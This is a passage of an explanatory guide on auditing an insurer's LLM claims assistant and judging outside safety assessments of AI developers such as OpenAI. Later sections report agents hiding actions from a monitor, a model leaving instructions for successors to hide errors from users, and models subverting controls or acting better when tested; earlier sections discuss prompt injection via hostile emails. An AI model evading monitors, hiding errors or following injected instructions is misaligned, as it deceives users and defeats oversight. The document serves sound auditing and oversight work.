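The reviewer should check the engineers' inventory against a source they didn't use to write it. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tells auditors to compare a developer's list of models with its training logs and deployment records. The insurer's reviewer could ask the bank which programs have credentials for the claims account. If the bank names two programs and the inventory lists only one, somebody may have forgotten a test program that can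 still make payments.

For the threat model, reviewers can use the draft classification of attacks that NIST (2026) released in November, which focuses on agents. It sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. One row of the insurer's threat model might describe a fraudster who wants money, can send emails, knows nothing about the template and acts after launch. Another might describe an employee of the supplier who can alter the weights before launch.

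The configuration review checks whether the running system's settings match the approved ones and whether the approved ones are sensible. For instance, OWASP recommends limiting how many requests one source can make, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Respan says a spending limit matters as much. Suppose the insurer handles 10,000 ordinary claims a day at 2 cents each in model fees, or 200 euros in total, while an email with hundreds of pages of attachments costs 2 euros. A limit of 10,000 requests a day would still let an attacker run up a bill of 20,000 euros a day.

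### Tests, logs and retests

OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends sending hand-made tool calls straight to the code that controls access, which is much the same test as replacing the model with a script. It also recommends provoking faults such as a full context window, a tool error or a half-finished task. At the insurer, the payment tool might transfer 240 euros and then time out before it confirms the payment. The assistant may then request the payment again, so the reviewer should cause this timeout on purpose and check the bank account for a second transfer.

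Under the same guidance, testers should decide before they start which layers to test, how deeply, and with how many attacks. They should then report each untested category as a finding. The insurer's testers cannot inspect the supplier's training data, so their report should mark poisoning of that data as "untested".

OWASP (2025) also published the first version of its *AI Testing Guide* in November 2025, with repeatable test cases for four layers. In the claims assistant, the application layer would include the template, filter and tools, and the data layer would include the index and customer records. The other two layers are the model and the servers. Besides security, the guide covers bias, invented facts and gradual decline in a model's performance, so a reviewer who adopts it has to decide which of these to include in the review.

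Guidance on log review is less settled. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, auditors should ensure that a model's developer logs all activity on its interfaces and regularly reviews the logs. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to study how logging should change for AI incidents and may update its general guide to log management. NIST is also considering separate guidance for attacks on AI systems and for malfunctions. Participants in the workshop behind these plans stressed that responders need clear responsibilities across vendors. Before launch, the insurer should agree with its supplier on who will answer questions about a disputed payment and how quickly.

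The Cloud Security Alliance wants each fix tied to a finding and applied at the right level, which may be the model, the data or the infrastructure. Accountable people, such as a risk officer, must approve the plan, and someone must retest the repaired model, with simulated attacks where relevant.

One successful retest is enough only if the fix is in code that a reviewer can read. Suppose a hostile email got a false claim paid in 5% of attempts, and the engineers then changed the template. Even if the change had no effect, the attack would fail in all of 20 retests 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The testers need 59 retests without a false payment to bring that chance below 5%. They should also reword the email, because the change may block only the original wording.

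The alliance's guidelines call for an independent assessment at least once a year, which is too infrequent for a hosted model that may change any week. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating. The insurer can require a new round of tests for each new model version, tool or template.

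### Which texts are ready to use

OWASP's publications are guidance without legal force. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is closer to an auditor's checklist, because it lists each control with the evidence to look for. The version above is for companies that develop models, so the insurer would mainly use it to question its supplier.

The European standards body ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, in December 2025 after national standards organisations voted for it. Its predecessor, a technical specification from April 2025, had 13 principles divided into 72 trackable items across five phases of a system's life, according to ETSI (2025). The principles include tracking assets, securing the supply chain, testing the system and monitoring its behaviour. Meeting the new standard is good evidence of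 care, but the Estonian standards body EVS (2025) lists no directive or regulation for it, so meeting it doesn't by itself show that a company complies with EU law.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct what it finds. A certificate therefore covers how the organisation manages AI, not how well its assistant handles claims. The Cloud Security Alliance treats an ISO 42001 report as one piece of evidence and tells auditors to check the report's scope. The insurer should ask whether its supplier's certificate includes the service that runs the hosted model.

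NIST's AI-specific texts are at an earlier stage. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) drafted a *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, which applies NIST's general security framework to AI. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and stopping attacks that use AI. The comment period ended in January 2026, and NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page still listed the draft's status as "Reviewing Comments" that autumn.

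NIST is also writing control overlays, which are selections of security controls, with guidance, that adapt a general baseline to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes five planned uses, including LLM assistants and single agents, either of which would suit the insurer. (NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) But the project page offers only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, a different use. The outline, *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), assumes that an organisation already has NIST's baseline controls for systems of moderate impact. An insurer that still shares one administrator password should start with that baseline.

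### The EU's duties on logging and cybersecurity

The EU's AI Act has binding rules on logging and security for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to record events automatically throughout its life, and companies that use the system generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against poisoned data and inputs designed to make the model fail. The article sets no maximum failure rate, so a company still has to argue that its system's level is appropriate.

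The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the EU published a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III of the act, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Annex III covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the date as 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which discusses the original proposal, lists the duties in Articles 12 and 15 among those the proposal would postpone.

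These articles may never apply to the claims assistant. Annex III's entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for people in life and health insurance, so an assistant that settles claims for damaged rugs is probably outside it. The insurer should have a lawyer confirm this, and check again if anyone proposes using the assistant to price health insurance.

Even for a system the annex covers, six months would be a poor target for keeping logs, because the customer whose claim the assistant refused in March did not complain until September.

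### Sorting OWASP's ten risks

OWASP's list includes some risks that a reviewer can assess by examining the pipeline and others that depend on what the model does. To separate them for the claims assistant, the reviewer can assume that the model could output anything. If the reviewer can still assess a risk under that assumption, the evidence comes from the pipeline.

| Risk in the 2026 list | What the reviewer has to find out | Source of the evidence |
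|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | How often the model follows a hostile email | Model |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Whose data can enter the prompt and where output can go; whether the model repeats its training data | Both |
| 3. Excessive agency | What each tool can do, and with which permissions | Pipeline |
| 4. Supply chain | Where each part came from and whether its hash matches | Pipeline |
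| 5. Data and model poisoning | Who can edit the index and training data; whether the model has a trigger | Both |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | Which limits apply to requests, input length and spending | Pipeline |
| 7. Misinformation | How often the model's decisions are wrong | Model |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | Whether the template contains anything secret | Pipeline |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Whether a search for one customer can return another's data | Pipeline |
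| 10. Improper output handling | What the code does with malformed output | Pipeline |

Six of the ten depend on the pipeline, two on the model and two on both. Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, a reviewer could test how often the model reveals its standing instructions, which would move hidden context exposure to the model's side. But according to Respan, OWASP says developers should never treat those instructions as a secret. If the template contains no passwords and no rules that depend on secrecy, the reviewer can assume it will leak without testing the model.

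Prompt injection belongs in the audit of the model because only tests show how often it succeeds. OWASP, like the NCSC, assumes that some injections will succeed, and the reviewer would check the limits on what those injections can do under OWASP's "excessive agency" category.

Of the two risks that depend on the model alone, practitioners rank one first, and the other causes a large share of recorded incidents. Code review that deals with six of the ten risks therefore doesn't necessarily deal with 60% of the danger.

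### What the incident data show

For the 2026 edition, OWASP combined the community's vote with incident data for the first time. Respan reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public databases of software vulnerabilities and AI harms, and that it classified 6,639 of them. The other 1,075 (14%) lacked enough detail to classify. The incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and the vote for three quarters.

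Prompt injection would not have made the top ten if ranked by number of incidents. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but victims may also fail to recognise an injection. For example, an insurer that doesn't store its prompts could easily record a payment caused by a hostile email as an ordinary mistake.

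The disagreement over misinformation goes the other way. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, so it finished seventh, up from ninth in 2025. The vote is probably the worse guide for the claims assistant. If an invented detail leads the assistant to wrongly refuse a claim, the security staff who vote on such lists may never see that as a security problem, but the customer still loses money.

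Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, and in this case the vote was consistent with the incidents. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says in the OWASP (2026) announcement that security measures have to be designed on the assumption that "AI will sometimes fail or be fooled", with enforceable controls around it. The project has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which covers how to enforce such controls while an agent is running.

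All these figures count incidents that somebody noticed and reported. They don't measure how many companies review their LLM applications or how often a review finds a serious flaw.

### Passing on documents alone

A company can satisfy many of these standards without anyone attacking its system during the audit. The Cloud Security Alliance's control on security testing requires a testing strategy with criteria for accepting new versions. Its five instructions to the auditor include verifying that a testing process is in place and ensuring that adversarial testing happens and leads to fixes. None requires the auditor to run an attack or sets a minimum number of tests or a maximum failure rate.

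Suppose the insurer's supplier tried 40 well-known attacks last year and reported that none worked. A lenient auditor could accept that report. By the same calculation as for other clean test runs, 40 independent attempts without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of about 7%, even for attacks of that kind. The report may also describe a version of the model that the supplier no longer serves.

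The insurer's own file could look just as good, with an approved policy that caps payments at 500 euros, a certificate, a logging procedure and a closed ticket for every flaw. All of these documents could be genuine even if the filter still reads "1.200" as one euro and twenty cents.

| Document in the file | What the reviewer should ask for instead |
|---|---|
| Policy that caps payments at 500 euros | A test payment of 501 euros, and one written as "1.200" |
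| Report of a clean adversarial test | The transcripts, the model version and a rerun with new attacks |
| ISO 42001 certificate | The certificate's scope, and proof that it includes this system |
| Logging procedure | Full records for 30 payments chosen from the bank statement |
| Closed ticket for a flaw | The original attack, repeated against the current version |

Thirty payments are few enough to check by hand. If one payment in ten lacked a full record, a random sample of 30 would include at least one such payment 96% of the time.

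Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, auditors read documents but also take samples, cross-check inventories and verify that somebody retested a repaired model. The guidelines leave room for professional judgement, so a strict auditor could use them to demand everything in the right-hand column. But they also allow a cheaper audit, and a company that pays for its own audit has a reason to prefer one.

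Documents still give the reviewer rules to compare the code with, such as a written limit of 500 euros, and name an owner who has to fix the filter. They also help the reviewer decide what to test. The reviewer should choose the payments, the attacks and the date, because a company that chooses them itself can prepare for the test.

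## Judging an outside assessment of an AI developer

The insurer's reviewer can choose the attacks and the date when testing the insurer's own pipeline. But the reviewer can't investigate from outside the supplier's company how it trained the model, what its own tests found or whether anybody watches its agents. For that, the insurer has to rely on outside assessors whom the supplier lets in, on terms the supplier has agreed to.

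Such assessments can find real faults. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to examine the system that monitors the company's own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to get around security limits and act with its user's full permissions. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. A tester who could only send prompts would probably have missed the monitoring flaw, because a model's replies don't show which actions a monitor records.

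Customers learned much less from the assessment than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. The summary came out on 22 October and described the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, so its information was at least three months old when it was published.

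### Six questions about any assessment

| Question | Answer that should worry the insurer |
|---|---|
| Who set the scope? | The developer chose the topic, and the assessor could not widen it |
| What could the assessor see? | Only the model's outputs, or only documents the developer picked |
| How long did the assessor have? | A few days before a release |
| Who paid? | The developer, which also decides whether to hire the assessor again |
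| Who could redact or delay the report? | The developer, without telling readers |
| When does the finding expire? | The report names no version and no date |

A developer usually knows where its systems are weak, so it can restrict an assessment to its strengths without lying. In September 2026, OpenAI published a list of four areas it wanted outside assessors to test, along with seven principles for their work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A published list is better than a private one because outsiders can see what is missing from it. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company's earlier practice as open-ended testing, in which outside teams applied their own methods to a particular risk, such as deception or hacking. Letting assessors choose their methods is valuable, but they also need to be able to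 follow a problem beyond the area where it started.

Money can bias an assessment even if every assessor is honest. Suppose a developer has a serious fault that each assessor would miss 40% of the time. If the developer hires one assessor and has to publish the report, it gets a clean report 40% of the time. If it hires three and publishes only the report it likes best, it has a clean one to publish 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). If it had to publish all three, they would all be clean only 6% of the time. Real assessors tend to miss the same things, so the differences would be smaller. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. It also recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry.

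The insurer should judge delays and redactions separately. One of OpenAI's seven principles gives it time to fix findings before an assessor publishes them. This is ordinary practice in computer security, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Redactions last longer than delays, and whether they are harmful depends on what the assessor is allowed to say about them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models and a good deal of unpublished information. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public information could appear in the public one. Readers who trust what the public report says may still not know which facts it leaves out.

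Readers most easily forget the last question. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. It recommends that every finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For example, a finding about the claims assistant might hold only until the supplier changes the model version or the filters.

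### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is the policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's claims and examine the whole company.

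The paper describes AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026 and recommends it as the starting point for all frontier developers. AAL-2 is its near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. An AAL-2 auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the organisation, including those from models that only employees use. The paper describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything that matters.

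AAL-4 seems far off, because the auditor would have to know that the model being examined is the one customers use, that the logs are complete, and that nobody kept a second set of training data elsewhere.

Even an AAL-4 audit would not show that the model has no hidden behaviour, because the level concerns deception by the company, and an honest company can be wrong about its own model. A high assurance level therefore gives the insurer reason to believe the audit's account of what the developer did and found, but the insurer should ask separately how much the developer's tests could have found.

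The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all carry out assessments and would benefit from more demand for them. This doesn't make the levels wrong, and a paper written to sell assessments would be unlikely to say that half of the levels are out of reach. But no independent body awards the levels yet, so an assessor that claims one is judging its own work. The paper proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees financial auditors in the US, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

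### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, grade only what an evaluator receives from the company. They separate access to the model, information about it, and time, then define three access levels and match each to a phrase in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't explain what that means.

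| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough | Phrase in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result | "more innovative" |

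Grey-box access lets a tester see some of the model's internal numbers, such as token probabilities. Suppose the toy customer-support model has a 1.9% probability of denying a refund. A black-box tester who ran the prompt 1,000 times would usually count between 11 and 27 denials, while a grey-box tester could read the probability from a single run. The advantage is smaller when the decision is spread over many tokens.

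Time matters as much as access to the model. Outside evaluators may get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with more time can repair a broken test and run it again, which reduces both false alarms and missed dangers.

Companies have reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. Token probabilities can reveal the size of a model's layers, and an evaluator who works for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards used in other industries, such as on-site reading rooms and accounts that expire, would mostly address these risks. They support this by comparison with those industries and don't offer a test of the safeguards at an AI company.

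An access level and an assurance level can differ for the same assessment. An evaluator might receive the weights and full documentation (AL3) to answer one question that the company chose, and never look at how the company handles incidents. The insurer would then have an excellent answer to the company's question, but the insurer may have asked a different one.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September 2026, after the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Later that month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model may do harm inside the company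 before release, many risks depend on the company's procedures, and a model that detects that it is being tested may behave better.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that evaluates AI systems, and Goodfire is an interpretability company.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it works with |
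|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, flagged behaviour |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
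| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | A few models, the tests and their results, safety documents |

Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than auditing because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of them. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money suggests Goodfire isn't desperate to please OpenAI, but a customer would still want to know about the offer.

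METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed more, a broad survey of misalignment. The two have also provisionally agreed on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not yet settled its scope.

### Apollo's terms

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full-time, that is about 17 times the labour METR and Redwood put into their three weeks. The team will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had already found a precedent in GPT-5.6 Sol, which began during training to leave instructions advising later versions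 to hide errors from users.

The team will test four claims:

1. Training did not give models a reason to subvert controls.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on the first claim and one on the other three. Each will describe the methods, the conclusions and the questions Apollo could not answer.

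OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information from the reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because it dislikes the finding. Apollo may then explain how the redaction affects what readers can conclude.

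Suppose Apollo finds that a model switched off a monitor in three of 40 runs. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the monitor's name and the transcripts from its report. Readers would learn that the model had switched off a monitor and that the evidence had been withheld. They would have to rely on Apollo's judgement, which is still better than relying on OpenAI's.

The rule on what staff say is stricter. Apollo can publish something an employee said in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in October, for example, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's records. If it couldn't see those records and OpenAI declined to confirm the statement, Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI from gossip and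 misunderstandings, but it also makes the findings that are hardest to prove from documents the easiest for OpenAI to keep out of a report.

OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may speak with, though Apollo can suggest names. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

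This may be the most damaging of the terms. Suppose five of 1,000 employees know about a serious problem. An assessor who interviewed 20 people at random would have only about a 10% chance of meeting any of the five, so being free to choose interviewees would not help much by itself. The assessor's best hope is that one of the five comes forward. An employee who knows that the company will hear about the conversation before it leads to anything has a good reason not to do so.

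Apollo has also worked with OpenAI before, including on stress tests of the training OpenAI uses to prevent scheming. That experience should make Apollo's team faster, but the team may now have to judge methods it helped to test. OpenAI's protocols for the assessments have sections on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, two of the safeguards *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends.

### Putting an assessment in the insurer's file

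Suppose the insurer's hosted model comes from OpenAI. The reviewer could record Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* like this:

| Question | Entry for Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|
| Scope | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training |
| Access | A few models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses; raw chains of thought; selected tests; many transcripts. OpenAI decides on requests for more |
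| Time | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Payment | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace |
| Redaction | OpenAI can request it. Transluce can say if it significantly affected the conclusions |
| Expiry | To be set by the insurer: the next change to the model or to the tests |

The entries don't fit any one of Charnock and colleagues' levels. Sending prompts and reading chains of thought is black-box access, which belongs to AL1. The internal tests and transcripts are closer to the "substantial" information of AL2, and six weeks is longer than the 20 working days at the top of their range. The insurer learns more from the three entries than from a single grade.

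Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But the two organizations intend to carry out a larger assessment with deeper access in early 2027, and Transluce might find that access harder to negotiate if its current findings embarrass OpenAI. Transluce has partly protected itself by promising to report which access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

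The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that only OpenAI uses. This barely affects the insurer today, because it uses a released model. But OpenAI may release one of its internal models next spring. If Transluce finds a fault in that model in December, customers may not hear about it, even though the board committee will.

All four assessments are of limited use to the insurer because of what they cover. OpenAI says that they focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. A report that Apollo found no subversion would be good news, but the insurer would learn almost nothing from it about how often the claims assistant follows an instruction in a hostile email or misreads the clause on water damage. Such a report would give the insurer no reason to raise its 500-euro limit.

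### Access like an employee's

Transluce itself states that its access is not comparable to that of an employee. METR had described in October what such access would ideally mean for experiments on unreleased models. It would cover the code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same question would have, including training code and simulation tools, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine argues that an investigation can't be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of it and gives each assessor different terms. (Its parent company is suing OpenAI.)

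Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments were very narrow in scope and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She says employees help an assessor find its blind spots.

Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI recently fired, recalls watching outside assessors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access. Altman had already promised far more, so Balesni asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" All three researchers see the programme as a retreat from that pledge. OpenAI ostensibly fired them over how they shared information with outside safety researchers, which gives them a grievance. They also know how the company handles such work. thezvi points out that the firings may make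 other employees more cautious with the new assessors.

He welcomes the assessments anyway, since OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to. His main objection is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as the primary job of an embedded evaluator. This is probably the most serious gap for a customer, because the insurer can test a model's answers itself but can't find out whether its supplier skipped a promised test to meet a release date.

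OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that a process exists for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

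The reply is fair but incomplete. The METR and Redwood pilot in the summer also had restrictive terms, and it found flaws that OpenAI then had to fix. The new terms are better in one important respect, because Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when redactions matter. But the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain why OpenAI can't meet a standard its own chief executive chose.

Trade secrets explain only some of the restrictions. AI companies worry that assessors could take confidential information to rivals, which is a good reason to make them use devices that never leave the building and to redact some material. It is a weaker reason for choosing whom the assessors may talk to, because OpenAI can already stop them from publishing what they hear.

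The pilots seem to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2 by the standards of *Frontier AI Auditing*. The assessors see much more non-public information than usual, but they don't examine the company as a whole, and OpenAI still decides what they see.

### What is binding and what is voluntary

No law required OpenAI to agree to these assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company linking them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) explains.

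The accord commits OpenAI to less than Altman promised. A company can have its safety controls independently assessed without giving anyone employee-level access, so OpenAI can plausibly claim to have kept its commitment to the White House even though critics say it broke its promise to the public. When a supplier says it has met its commitments on outside assessment, the insurer should check which promise it means.

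Signing the EU's code of practice is also voluntary, but developers that sign agree to give outside evaluators appropriate access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, a company could meet the lowest of the code's standards by giving evaluators black-box access and minimal information.

The AI Act behind the code is binding. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, either itself or through independent experts, and demand access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. This power is stronger than anything Apollo or Transluce could negotiate, because the developer can't decline without risking a fine. But the Commission decides when to use it, mainly if a company's documents are not enough or it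 suspects a serious risk, so the act doesn't give the insurer a yearly audit to read.

Lawsuits are another way to get evidence, because a court can order a company to produce messages and documents that it could refuse to show an assessor. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. These are allegations, and a case like this can take years.

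For now, the insurer controls only its contract with the supplier. The contract can require the supplier to provide each public assessment of the model, along with the terms under which the assessor worked, and to tell the insurer within a few days when a change to the model or its safeguards makes a finding out of date. A large supplier may refuse to negotiate with one insurer over a claims assistant. In that case, the reviewer can write "no current outside assessment" in the file and set the payment limit as if no outside assessment had been done.
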